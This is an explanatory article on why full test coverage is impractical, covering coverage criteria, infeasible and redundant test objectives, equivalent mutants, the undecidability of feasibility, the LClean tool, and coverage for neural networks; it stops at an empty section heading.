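# Why full test coverage is impractical, and how test objectives are chosen for ordinary software and neural networks

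## What is a test objective, and what does full coverage require?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Even a small program accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so testers choose a few and need a way to judge whether they chose well. The standard method, in use since the 1960s, is to list parts of the program and measure coverage, the share of those parts that the tests exercise.

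Full coverage means meeting 100% of the test objectives, which developers rarely do. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, call it impractical even for conventional programs, because no input can meet some objectives and others are not worth the effort. Developers therefore prune the list of objectives and rank what remains. For deep neural networks (DNNs), which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, Kim and colleagues similarly propose concentrating on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour.

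A test is one run of a program on a specific input, together with a check of the result against an expected one. A test suite is a set of tests. In their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) use "fault" for a defect in the software, such as a wrong operator, and "failure" for a run that produces wrong output. A fault can remain in a program for years and cause a failure only on some rare input.

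The list comes from a coverage criterion. Kim and colleagues quote the definition in Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's testing textbook: "a rule or collection of rules that impose specific test requirements" on a set of tests, and that describe those requirements completely and unambiguously. Apply the rule "execute every statement" to a program of 400 statements and the result is 400 requirements. Each is a test objective, one specific thing that a suite should exercise. (The literature also has "test requirement", "test goal" and "test obligation" for the same thing.) The coverage ratio is then a plain fraction:

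coverage ratio = objectives that at least one test meets ÷ all objectives on the list

Most test objectives can be written as a location in the code and a condition on the values that the program's variables hold there. *Time to Clean Your Test Objectives* (Marcozzi, Bardin and colleagues, 2018) calls this pair a label. A test meets the objective if its run reaches the location when the condition is true. Labels let one tool handle objectives from many criteria at once, though they fit some criteria better than others.

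### One function, six criteria

The function below computes the price of a cinema ticket. People under 18 and members pay 4 less, and evening showings cost 2 more.

```
1  function ticket_price(age, member, evening)
2      price = 10
3      if age < 18 or member
4          price = price - 4
5      if evening
6          price = price + 2
7      return price
```

Statement coverage has one objective for each of the six statements on lines 2 to 7. Written as a label, each objective is the statement's location with a condition that is always true, because a test only has to reach the statement. A single test meets all six objectives. Its input is a twelve-year-old member in the evening, and the expected price is 8.

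Branch coverage has one objective for each outcome of each decision, where a decision is the whole true-or-false expression after an "if". Two decisions give four branches. Both decisions are true for the twelve-year-old, so that test alone reaches 50% branch coverage. A second test, with a thirty-year-old non-member in the afternoon who should pay 10, covers the other two branches. A suite with full branch coverage always has full statement coverage too, because runs that follow every connection in the program also execute every statement. The converse is false, since the twelve-year-old's test executes every statement but takes only half the branches.

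Condition coverage applies to the individual conditions within each decision. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no smaller one, and the function has three: age < 18, member, and evening. Each must be true at least once and false at least once, which makes six objectives. The same two tests meet all of them. (This assumes a language that evaluates both sides of an "or". Many languages skip the second side when the first is true, so the skipped condition has no value to count.) Condition coverage does not guarantee branch coverage. If one test uses a child who is not a member and another uses an adult who is, each condition on line 3 is true once and false once, but both people get the discount, so neither test takes the full-price branch.

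The first pair of tests scores 100% on all three criteria, but it would not catch the mistake if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" on line 3. The child member would still get the discount, the adult non-member still would not, and both tests would pass. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who check aviation software, makes the same point with the decision (A or B). A test with both conditions true and a test with both false give the same results for (A or B), (A and B), A alone, and B alone.

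Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. On top of the branch and condition objectives, the suite must show that each condition affects the outcome of its decision independently. For each condition there must be two tests in which that condition changes, the other conditions in the decision stay the same, and the outcome of the decision flips. For the ticket function three tests do it:

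- a child non-member in the evening, who should pay 8
- an adult member in the afternoon, who should pay 6
- an adult non-member in the afternoon, who should pay 10

For line 3, the child and the adult non-member differ only in age, and the two adults differ only in membership. With the mistyped "and", the child would pay 12 and the test would fail. Aviation guidance requires MC/DC for level A software, on which safe flight and landing depend. An MC/DC objective is awkward to write as a label because it compares two runs, while a label describes a moment in a single run. Marcozzi and colleagues' tool uses a variant that splits the comparison into two objectives, one where the condition is true and decides the outcome, and one where it is false and decides the outcome.

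Path coverage has one objective for every complete route from the start of the function to its end. Two successive "if" statements, each taken or skipped, give four routes. The three MC/DC tests cover three of them. The fourth is the route for an adult non-member in the evening, who should pay 12. A path is a sequence of locations, so it does not fit the label format either.

For mutation coverage, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change. A test kills a mutant if the mutant gives a different result from the original. Every mutant is an objective, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the five kinds of change that Google's system makes. Three of them apply to the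 operators in the ticket function. The tool can replace the minus on line 4 with a plus, a multiplication, a division or a remainder, or keep only one of the two operands, which gives six mutants. The plus on line 6 also gives six. The "or" gives five, because the tool can replace it with "and", keep either side alone, or make the condition always true or always false. The "<" gives another five, for a total of 22. The other two kinds of change, removing statements and inserting unary operators such as a negation, would add more.

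The three MC/DC tests kill 21 of the 22 mutants. The remaining mutant has "age <= 18" where the original has "age < 18", and only a test with an 18-year-old non-member can detect it. None of the other five criteria gives a reason to test that age, although boundary mistakes like this are among the most common in programming.

| Criterion | Objectives in the ticket function | Number | Fewest tests that meet them all |
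|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | each statement runs | 6 | 1 |
| Branch | each "if" goes both ways | 4 | 2 |
| Condition | each condition is true once and false once | 6 | 2 |
| MC/DC | each condition alone flips its decision | 3 | 3 |
| Path | each route from start to end | 4 | 4 |
| Mutation (three kinds of change) | each mutant dies | 22 | 3 |

Mutation needs only three tests here because one well-chosen test can kill many mutants. Once an eighteen-year-old replaces the thirty-year-old non-member, the three tests kill all 22. The number of objectives is therefore a poor guide to the number of tests needed to meet them. Labels can express mutants only in a weak form. For the change from minus to plus on line 4, the label requires price - 4 and price + 4 to differ at that point, but it doesn't require the difference to show up in the result.

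### How the lists grow

These numbers are all small for a seven-line function, but in longer code the number of paths grows much faster than the number of branches. Ten successive "if" statements have 20 branches, and if their conditions are independent of one another, two tests cover all 20, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. The same ten statements have 1,024 paths, because each "if" doubles the number. Thirty such statements have 60 branches and more than a billion paths.

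A loop that can repeat any number of times adds a separate path for each possible number of repetitions. Pezzè and Young (2007) point out in *Structural Testing*, a textbook chapter, that path coverage is then zero however many tests anyone runs, because its denominator, the total number of paths, is infinite.

Testers who care about paths through the code therefore use finite substitutes. One, the loop boundary criterion, has three objectives per loop: skip it, run it exactly once, and run it more than once. Pezzè and Young justify these objectives by comparison with a proof that the loop is correct, which would have to treat much the same cases. They also give the example of a linked-list search that fails only when the item is second in the list, which is when the loop body runs exactly once. Tests that merely cover every statement and branch can miss this fault. Another substitute counts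 only independent paths, meaning paths whose branch counts can't be produced by adding and subtracting those of the others. Ten successive "if" statements have 1,024 paths, but only 11 independent ones.

Combinations also multiply within a single decision, where n independent conditions have 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of airborne equipment. More than 16,000 had just one condition, which needs only two tests, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years. MC/DC needs a minimum of n + 1 tests for n conditions, so 37 could be enough. Its designers wanted most of the benefit of trying every combination, with a number of tests that grows only linearly.

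Pezzè and Young sort criteria on this basis. Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage are among the criteria that a suite can satisfy with a number of tests at most proportional to the size of the program. They consider the rest, of which path coverage is the strongest, to be mainly of theoretical interest. Full coverage can therefore take a morning or be impossible, depending on the criterion, and a coverage percentage means very little unless the criterion is stated.

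### Running code is not checking it

Five of the six criteria concern only what the tests execute. Petrović and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with a short function called view(), which creates an empty buffer (a temporary store for data), appends the program's internal data to it, and returns it. The tests call the function, so every line counts as covered, but none of them checks the returned buffer's contents. If a developer deletes the line that appends the data, the function becomes useless but every test still passes. A coverage report doesn't reveal the problem, but a mutation report lists the version without that line as a surviving mutant, so the developer can see which check is missing.

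The same would happen with the ticket function if the three MC/DC tests called it without checking the price against the expected one. Statement, branch, condition and MC/DC coverage would all stay at 100%, but the mutation score would fall from 21 out of 22 to zero.

Even careful checking can miss a fault, because a faulty line can run and still produce the right answer. Pezzè and Young give the example of a function that decodes web addresses, where a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for one character. The code should multiply the first digit by 16. If the programmer typed 6 instead, any test whose first digit is 0 would run the faulty line and still get the correct character, because zero times either number is zero.

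Some faults are caused by missing code. If the specification says that the function should skip control characters, and nobody wrote the code to skip them, a criterion that derives its objectives from the code will have none for that requirement. A program can therefore reach 100% coverage without doing everything its specification requires. This is why Pezzè and Young want testers to derive tests from the specification first, then use the structure of the code to find what those tests missed.

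### What the ratio is for

That advice points to one of two uses of coverage, which require very different things of the measure. The first use is as a stopping rule, which Zhu and colleagues define formally as a function that takes a program, a specification and a test suite and returns true if the testing is enough and false if it should continue. A ratio between 0 and 1 becomes a stopping rule once someone picks a threshold, such as 0.8. Zhu and colleagues add that testing commonly stops when the money or time runs out.

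The second use is to find untested code, since an unmet objective shows where to look next. Pezzè and Young think this use is more valuable in practice. In their example, a specification for a table of data leaves the storage method to the programmer, who chooses a hash table. A hash table needs special handling when two items land in the same slot. A tester working from the specification has no reason to think of such collisions, so the branch that handles them will show up as uncovered.

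Aviation practice relies on this second use. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. An uncovered part may be missing a test or a written requirement, or it may do something nobody asked for. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing a test straight from the uncovered code. Someone who does that tends to take whatever the code outputs as the expected result, so the test passes whether or not the code is right.

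As a pointer, coverage needs little more than a list with some items ticked off. A stopping rule needs a number that behaves itself. Kim and colleagues set out three properties:

- **Adding tests never lowers the value.** If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y), where f is the coverage measure. The technical name is monotonicity.
- **Order does not matter.** The same tests give the same value in whatever sequence they run.
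- **There is a known maximum.** Without one, nobody can say how far there is to go.

An ordinary coverage ratio has the first two properties automatically, because a suite meets every objective that at least one of its tests meets. Adding a test therefore never lowers the total, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. The third property follows if the list of objectives is finite. A plausible measure can easily lack these properties. For example, adding a short, useful test for an error message lowers the average number of statements executed per test, so a tester who wanted a good score would leave that test out.

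Monotonicity means that adding tests to a suite never lowers its coverage, but a suite with more tests can still cover less than a different, smaller one. Pezzè and Young compare a suite of three tests that executes 17 of the 18 statements in their decoding function with a single longer test that executes all 18. Order independence applies to the suite's total coverage, but not to the number of new statements each test adds. In another of their examples, a test executes 16 of the 18 statements when it runs first but adds only one new statement when it runs after another test.

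Zhu and colleagues give related axioms. The empty suite must score 0, a suite of every possible input must score 1, and adding tests must never lower the score. A single objective that no input can meet, such as executing an unreachable statement, violates the second axiom because it keeps the ratio below 1 even after every input has been tried. Path coverage has a different problem, which is that its list of objectives is infinite.

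### Where a neural network keeps its behaviour

The discussion so far assumes that a program's behaviour is written in its statements and branches, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, which are learned from data. A network consists of small units of calculation called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, each later layer works on activations from earlier ones, and the last gives the answer, perhaps a score for "cat" and a score for "truck". To set the weights, developers run the network on training data, typically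 examples with the correct answers attached, while an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the errors. They hold back other examples, the test data, to check how the network does on inputs that weren't used to adjust the weights. The written code mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs much the same lines for a cat as for a truck, so one photograph can bring statement coverage close to 100% while giving almost no evidence of whether the network can tell the two apart. That ability depends on the learned weights and shows in the activations, which vary continuously and don't divide naturally into two outcomes as an "if" does. Criteria for networks therefore mostly build their objectives from activations, for example by requiring each neuron's activation to exceed a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

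## Why can some objectives never be met?

Testers call an objective infeasible if no input can meet it. Such objectives arise easily because coverage tools list every statement, branch or mutant they find in the text of the code, without checking which values the variables can have.

### Dead code, contradictions and harmless changes

Unreachable code is the simplest case. Suppose a cautious programmer adds two lines to the ticket function, just before it returns the price:

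```
if price < 0
    price = 0
```

The price starts at 10, may fall by 4 and may rise by 2, so it is always 6, 8, 10 or 12. The second line never runs, but statement coverage still includes it as a test objective. In *Structural Testing*, Pezzè and Young attribute unreachable code to defensive checks like this one and to the reuse of code that is more general than the program needs. Large amounts of "fossil" code may also build up in unmanageable old systems, but some unreachable code is common even in well-maintained software.

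Other objectives are impossible because they contradict themselves. Pezzè and Young give this example, which forces a number into the range 0 to 10:

```
if a < 0  then a = 0
if a > 10 then a = 10
```

Path coverage counts four paths through the two lines, but no input can take both "then" branches, because the first sets a to 0, which is not greater than 10. Path coverage therefore cannot exceed three out of four, even though the inputs −5 and 20 together cover all four branches. Conditions within one decision can also conflict. In "a > 0 and a < 10", the two conditions are never both false. Marcozzi and colleagues show a program that classifies triangles, where two of the objectives are impossible because they require two pairs of sides to be equal and the remaining pair to be unequal.

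For mutation coverage, the infeasible objectives are the equivalent mutants. This code returns the larger of two numbers:

```
if a > b  return a
else      return b
```

In mutation testing, each objective is to kill a mutant, which means finding a test that gives a different result on a slightly changed copy of the code. This is impossible when the change never affects the result. For example, if a function returns the larger of a and b, changing "a > b" to "a >= b" makes it take a different branch when a equals b, but it still returns the same number.

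Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, write that a test must do three things to kill a mutant: reach the changed code, make the program's internal state differ from the original's, and carry that difference through to the output. The ">=" mutant fails at the last step, and any mutant of unreachable code fails at the first. A mutant fails at the middle step if, for example, it replaces x with its absolute value in code that runs only when x is zero or more. A test would need x ≥ 0 to reach the change and x < 0 for the change to matter, which is the same sort of contradiction as in the impossible path. Offutt and Pan (1994), in *Using Constraints to Detect Equivalent Mutants*, proposed finding equivalent mutants by writing such requirements as mathematical constraints. Offutt and Pan (1997) later classed equivalent mutants and unreachable statements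 as instances of one general problem, the feasible path problem.

Equivalent mutants in real programs are harder to spot. *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2010) describes one from XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML. The mutant changes an operator so that a check on the output format always succeeds. This looks like a serious fault, but the program only performs the check when a certain flag is on, and the only code that turns the flag on has already made the same check. A developer has to find that code to see that the mutant is equivalent.

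Whether an objective is impossible also depends on what a test may do. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, give the example of a procedure that uses a loop to print the first n characters of a string. If the rest of the program always calls the procedure with n above zero, no input to the whole program makes it skip the loop, but a tester who calls it directly can pass zero. Frankl and Weyuker suggest writing down the condition, here n > 0, and keeping it with the tests, because a later change to the program may make it false and the objective feasible. Kushigian and colleagues also had to limit what a test may do before they could judge mutants. They ruled out tests that measure running time, so a mutant that gives the right answers ten times more slowly counts as equivalent.

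### Why no algorithm can find them all

No algorithm can take any program and any objective and always report correctly whether the objective is feasible. The argument needs only a two-line program:

```
1  run P on w
2  print "done"
```

P stands for any program at all, and w for any input to it. The two-line program takes no notice of its own input, so it does the same thing every time. (Assume that line 1 also catches crashes, so that a crash counts as stopping.)

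1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and any statement in it, always finishes, and correctly reports whether some input reaches the statement.
2. Pick any P and w, write the two-line program, and run the checker on line 2.
3. Line 2 runs exactly when P eventually stops on w. If P loops for ever, line 2 never runs.
4. The checker's report therefore settles whether P stops on w. Since P and w could be anything, the checker settles this for every program and every input.
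5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. This is the halting problem. So the checker cannot exist.

The usual proof of Turing's result is by contradiction. If a halting checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of another program, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is impossible, so no halting checker can exist.

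The same argument applies to mutants. If a mutant changes "done" to "finished" on line 2, its output differs from the original's exactly when P stops. The mutant is equivalent if P runs for ever, so a checker for equivalent mutants would solve the halting problem. *Medusa* (Kushigian, Rawat and Just, 2019) states that detecting equivalent mutants is undecidable even when they contain a single change, as this one does. Zhu and colleagues credit the result for unreachable code to Weyuker's work of 1979, the year her paper *The applicability of program schema results to programs* appeared.

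If an objective is feasible, a search will eventually confirm it by running the first input for one second, then the first two inputs for two seconds each, and so on, but the search never ends if the objective is infeasible.

People can still settle particular cases. It is obvious that 0 is not greater than 10, and the tools described in the next section automatically prove many objectives infeasible. Kushigian and colleagues found that only 30% of the equivalent mutants they studied required reasoning about whether a difference would reach the output. Undecidability means that any tool that never gives a wrong answer must give no answer for some objectives.

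### Code without loops

The proof depends on the possibility that P runs forever. If the code has no loops or recursive calls and its inputs are fixed-size integers, the question is decidable, because every run ends and a computer could in principle try all of the finitely many inputs. But two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

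Logic offers a better method. Goldberg, Wang and Zimmerman (1994), in *Applications of Feasible Path Analysis to Program Testing*, built a system that turns a path through a procedure into a formula, which some set of values makes true exactly when the path is feasible. A variable's value changes as the program runs, so the formula needs separate names for the old and new values. For the impossible path in Pezzè and Young's example, the formula is:

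a₀ < 0 and a₁ = 0 and a₁ > 10

Here a₀ is the input and a₁ is the value after the first assignment. No numbers make all three parts true.

A fixed-size integer is a row of bits, so for loop-free code the formula reduces to one with only true-or-false variables, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Finding out whether some choice of values makes such a formula true is the satisfiability problem. Conversely, we can turn any such formula into a function that takes the variables as inputs and contains "if (formula) then S". Statement S is reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding feasibility in loop-free code is as hard as satisfiability.

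Satisfiability is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly by running the code on the proposed input, and a fast method for solving satisfiability would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows whether any method is fast on every formula. This is the P versus NP question, and NP-completeness does not by itself show that the time must grow exponentially. Many formulas from real code are still easy to solve. On the procedure that Goldberg and colleagues describe as typical, their theorem prover took about two seconds per question.

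### How common infeasible objectives are

Infeasible paths, which no test data can execute, were an early problem for path testing. In *Experience with Path Analysis and Testing of Programs*, Woodward, Hedley and Hennell (1980) listed as a practical difficulty that many of the chosen paths may be infeasible. Goldberg and colleagues later found that about half of the paths were feasible in procedures with roughly 20 successive "if" statements.

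A few contradictions between conditions can make more than half the paths impossible. Twenty "if" statements have about a million paths. If two of the conditions can never both be true and the others are independent, a quarter of those paths are impossible. Two separate pairs like this leave 56% of the paths, and three leave 42%, although all 40 branches may still be reachable. Infeasibility therefore affects path criteria far more than branch coverage.

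Criteria based on data flow have the same problem. They require tests to carry a value from where the program stores it in a variable to a place where the program uses it. Goldberg and colleagues quote a 1990 study in which Weyuker applied the most demanding of these criteria. The number of tests was manageable, and the main practical difficulty was working out which of the required paths were executable.

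Schuler and Zeller took seven open-source Java programs and picked 20 mutants from each that the existing tests had executed but not killed. They judged all 140 by hand, and they had to write a test that killed a mutant to show that it was not equivalent. They found that 63 of the mutants (45%) were equivalent, and the share ranged from 25% in one program to 70% in another. Judging a mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

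The share of equivalent mutants also varies with the kind of change. *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2012), the journal version of the study, breaks down the same 140 mutants by type. Of the 78 that altered a numerical constant, 56% were equivalent, compared with 30% of the 43 that removed a method call.

Kushigian and colleagues examined many more mutants, 1,992 from seven Java projects, and report a rate that looks completely different. Their estimate for the median project is 2.97%. Most of the gap comes from the denominator. The 2.97% is a share of all the mutants that the tool generates, and the 45% is a share of those that survive the tests. Over all mutants, Schuler and Zeller's own figure is 7.39%. Tests kill only mutants that aren't equivalent, so the equivalent ones pile up among the survivors:

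equivalent share of survivors = equivalent share of all mutants ÷ share of mutants that survive

If 5% of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80%, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. That share rises to half if the tests kill 90%, and to all of the survivors if they kill 95%. Schuler and Zeller conclude that as a test suite improves, a larger share of a developer's remaining effort goes into objectives that cannot be met.

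Even 2.97% comes to an estimated 5,946 objectives for Math, which has the most mutants of Kushigian and colleagues' seven projects. Their judgements took about five minutes each, less than Schuler and Zeller's, but the work still took over 160 hours in total.

### A weak suite or an impossible objective?

Suppose that a suite meets 40 of 50 objectives. If the other ten are infeasible, the suite has done everything that the criterion can ask for. If they are feasible, a fifth of the list is still waiting for tests. The coverage ratio is 80% either way. Marcozzi and colleagues point to this as a main harm of infeasible objectives: testers often can't tell whether their tests are weak or the objective is impossible, and may spend much of their budget trying to meet it. (Testers of neural networks face a similar doubt when no test input pushes a neuron's activation into some range.)

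One of Schuler and Zeller's programs, a Java library of helper functions, had about 2,200 surviving mutants. Judging one took eight minutes on average, so judging them all would take nearly 300 hours. In the sample from that program, 70% of the mutants were equivalent.

One common workaround is to ask for less than 100%, for example 90% of the blocks of code, on the assumption that no more than a tenth are unreachable. Pezzè and Young call this easy but rather unsatisfactory, because the allowance will be too small for some parts of a program and too generous for others. Aviation guidance instead requires engineers to justify each MC/DC objective they leave unmet. This separates sensible defensive checks from sloppy code, but someone has to read and understand every case, which becomes too much work when a criterion produces many infeasible paths.

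### Counting only the feasible objectives

A more principled fix is to change the definition of each criterion so that it requires only the objectives that some input can meet. Frankl and Weyuker did this for the data flow criteria. They wanted every criterion to be "applicable", meaning that for every program some set of tests satisfies it. Statement, branch and path coverage are not applicable in this sense. Frankl and Weyuker's example is a loop that always runs exactly five times. Path coverage requires a path for every number of repetitions, but only the path with five can happen, so a program containing this loop would fail path coverage even if someone tested every possible input.

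Frankl and Weyuker redefined their criteria to drop infeasible items from the list of what tests must cover, so that every program has a test suite that satisfies them. They had considered applying each criterion only to programs where full coverage is possible, but rejected this because it excludes many typical programs and because no algorithm can decide which programs qualify. Zhu and colleagues call a criterion with the infeasible items removed its feasible version. They note that full path coverage can still be impossible under this version, because the list of paths can still be infinite.

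Counting only feasible objectives leaves a different question undecidable. If a tester runs the two-line program for a day and then gives up, the test has executed line 1 but not line 2. Under the feasible version of statement coverage, the suite is complete if P runs forever, and incomplete if P would have stopped on the second day. Frankl and Weyuker describe this as a trade. No algorithm can decide whether a satisfactory suite exists under the original criteria. Under the feasible criteria, one always exists, but no algorithm can decide whether a given suite is satisfactory. The only easy case is a suite that meets every original objective.

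The mutation score's denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. The exact score of a suite with surviving mutants is therefore unknown until someone has judged whether each survivor is equivalent.

Feasible versions can also be weaker than they look. One of the original data flow criteria requires tests to carry each value to its uses along routes that visit no point in the code twice, and meeting it guarantees full statement coverage. Frankl and Weyuker wrote a short program with a loop that always runs twice between the place that stores a value and a statement that uses it. Every route the criterion requires to that statement skips the loop, so no test can follow any of them, and the feasible version drops them all. A suite can then satisfy the feasible version without ever executing the statement, although other inputs reach it easily.

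An objective may also be impossible to meet because the program has a fault, and testers who drop the objective without finding out why can miss that fault. In 2014 Apple fixed a security flaw caused by an accidentally repeated line of code that jumped to the end of a function. The jump made a later step in checking a server's signature unreachable, so the check could succeed when it should have failed. No test could have executed that step, and the right response was to fix the program rather than drop the objective.

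A tester can safely remove the objectives that someone has proved infeasible, after looking at why, and leave the doubtful ones in. The ratio is then a lower bound on coverage of the feasible objectives. In the example with 40 of 50 objectives met, proving that four of the other ten are infeasible raises the bound from 80% to 87% (40 of 46). The true figure lies between 87% and 100%.

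## How are impossible and redundant objectives found and removed?

Ordinary coverage tools leave testers to find and remove impossible and redundant objectives themselves. JaCoCo, a common coverage tool for Java, counts infeasible branches as missed, according to *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), a paper on generating tests with language models. To avoid this, a tool has to show that an objective is infeasible. It can also look for redundant objectives, which some input can meet but which never require an extra test.

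### Fourteen objectives for a triangle

Marcozzi and colleagues illustrate both problems with the triangle program mentioned earlier. It takes the three sides x, y and z and sets "type" to 0 if all the sides differ, 1 if exactly two are equal, and 2 if all three are equal.

```
1  type = 0
2  if x == y and y == z
3      type = type + 1
4  if x == y or y == z or x == z
5      type = type + 1
```

The example has fourteen objectives from four criteria. One criterion, multiple condition coverage, requires every combination of true and false within a decision. To cover a weak mutant of line 5, a test must make the changed expression give a different value from type + 1.

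| No. | Line | Condition to make true | Criterion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x == y and y == z | branch | needed |
| 2 | 2 | x != y or y != z | branch | subsumed by 6 |
| 3 | 2 | x == y | condition | subsumed by 1 |
| 4 | 2 | x != y | condition | subsumed by 6 |
| 5 | 4 | at least one pair is equal | branch | subsumed by 1 |
| 6 | 4 | no pair is equal | branch | needed |
| 7 | 4 | x == y | condition | same as 3 |
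| 8 | 4 | x != y | condition | same as 4 |
| 9 | 4 | x != y, y == z and x == z | multiple condition | infeasible |
| 10 | 4 | x == y, y != z and x == z | multiple condition | infeasible |
| 11 | 5 | type + 1 != type + 2 | weak mutation | subsumed by 13 |
| 12 | 5 | type + 1 != type | weak mutation | same as 11 |
| 13 | 5 | type + 1 != −type + 1 | weak mutation | same as 1 |
| 14 | 5 | type + 1 != 1 | weak mutation | same as 13 |

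Objectives 3 and 7 are the same condition in two places, and x and y don't change in between, so a test that meets one always meets the other. Objective 1 subsumes objective 5 because a triangle with three equal sides has at least one equal pair. Every test that reaches line 5 meets objectives 11 and 12. Objectives 13 and 14 also require "type" to be nonzero at that point, which happens only if the triangle is equilateral.

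Suppose the only test has sides 1, 2 and 1, which strictly form a flat triangle. The decision on line 2 is false and the one on line 4 is true, so the test meets objectives 2 and 5. That is two of the four branches, or 50% branch coverage. But both objectives are redundant. Removing them leaves only objectives 1 and 6, neither of which the test meets, so branch coverage falls to 0%.

Redundant objectives can also lower a coverage ratio. A test with three different sides meets four of the twelve feasible objectives (33%), and a test with three equal sides meets eight (67%). But if only the two needed objectives are counted, each test meets one of them (50%).

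Those two tests together meet all twelve feasible objectives, yet neither uses an isosceles triangle. If the programmer had typed "and" for both uses of "or" on line 4, both tests would still pass, and the program would call every isosceles triangle scalene. The test with sides 1, 2 and 1 would catch that mistake, despite its score of 0%. Removing redundant objectives gives a better measure of how much of the list remains, but it doesn't add missing objectives. Here the list includes only two of the possible combinations of the three conditions on line 4, and both are infeasible.

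### Turning objectives into proofs

Marcozzi and colleagues built LClean, a tool that removes such objectives from C programs. It turns each label (a pair of a location and a condition, as described earlier) into an assertion, a claim that a condition always holds at a given point in the program. A prover then tries to show that no run can violate the assertion.

LClean first looks for infeasible objectives. It replaces each label with an assertion that the label's condition is false. If the prover proves the assertion, no test can meet the objective. For objective 9, the assertion is that x != y, y == z and x == z are never all true.

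The prover works backwards from the assertion, finding at each statement what must be true beforehand. The technical name is weakest-precondition calculus. Take the cautious lines added earlier to the ticket function, which set the price to 0 if it is below 0. To show that the price is never below 0 at that point, the prover would reason as follows:

1. The previous statement adds 2 or does nothing, so a price of at least 0 before it is enough.
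2. The statement before that may subtract 4, so a price of at least 4 is enough there.
3. The first statement sets the price to 10, which is at least 4 whatever the inputs are.

The assertion therefore always holds, and the statement that resets the price is unreachable. In harder cases the prover derives a formula about the inputs and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide whether any values make a formula true.

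LClean next uses a prover to check whether each remaining label's condition, such as "type + 1 is different from type + 2", is always true at that point in the code. If the prover succeeds, any test that reaches the label meets the objective. When several such objectives lie in code that always runs together, LClean keeps one.

In its last step, LClean looks for implications between labels. Within each stretch of code that always runs together, it stores the value of every label's condition in a new variable. At the end of the stretch, it asserts for each pair of labels that if the first condition was true, so was the second. If this assertion is proved, the first objective subsumes the second. LClean merges objectives that subsume each other, since they are duplicates.

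A tool must remove infeasible objectives before this last step. The condition in objective 9 is never true, so "if 9 then 1" always holds. A tool that checked implications first would find that objective 9 subsumes objective 1, so it would delete the useful objective 1 and keep the impossible objective 9.

Comparing every pair of objectives would take far too long, so LClean compares only pairs within the same block of code. In Marcozzi and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the number of pairs from more than 10 billion to about 3.4 million. The researchers think it reasonable to expect many redundant objectives within a block, because neighbouring objectives tend to concern closely connected code.

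### What LClean removed and what it missed

The experiment covered 14 C programs, ranging from 153 lines to 196,888 for the database system SQLite. LClean removed about one objective in nine.

| Criterion | Objectives | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 27,638 | 1,291 | 5% |
| Multiple condition | 30,156 | 1,544 | 5% |
| MC/DC variant | 27,638 | 1,729 | 6% |
| Weak mutation | 136,753 | 20,198 | 15% |
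| Total | 222,185 | 24,762 | 11% |

Of the objectives removed, 13% were infeasible, 46% were duplicates and 41% were subsumed by another objective. Marcozzi and colleagues checked 100 of the removed objectives by hand, chosen at random from the larger programs, and found no mistakes.

All this took 94 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores. Processing SQLite's 90,240 weak mutation objectives took about 69 of those hours and removed 13,692 objectives. Most of that time went to the last step, which compares pairs of objectives. Without it, the same run takes about 9 hours and removes 4,566.

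The 11% is a minimum, because LClean keeps every objective that it can't prove infeasible or redundant. It misses some because it takes shortcuts. Objectives 1 and 13 in the triangle program are duplicates, but they lie in different blocks, so LClean never compares them and keeps three objectives where two would do. It also analyses each function in isolation. If the rest of the program only calls a function with a positive number, LClean still keeps objectives that require the input to be zero. Other limits are harder to remove. The solver may run out of time or fail to reach an answer, and some failures are unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable. Labels also can't express full MC/DC or the data flow criteria.

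LClean misses some infeasible objectives because it looks at one function at a time. LUncov, an earlier tool that finds only infeasible objectives, tracks the possible values of variables across the whole program. On 1,270 objectives from a shared benchmark, LUncov proved 118 infeasible in 17 minutes, while LClean's first step proved 75 in under two minutes. With all its steps, LClean removed 487 objectives (38%) in about nine minutes. The share of objectives a tool can remove evidently depends a great deal on the program.

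Another approach uses a good test suite instead of proofs. It treats an objective as infeasible if no test meets it, and two objectives as duplicates if the same tests always meet both. Marcozzi and colleagues tried this on seven small programs with thorough test suites. The approach marked 89% of the objectives for removal, against the 14% that LClean proved, and took twelve times as long as LClean. Many of the extra removals were mistakes, because two objectives can look identical when the suite has no test that meets only one of them.

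### Comparing compiled code

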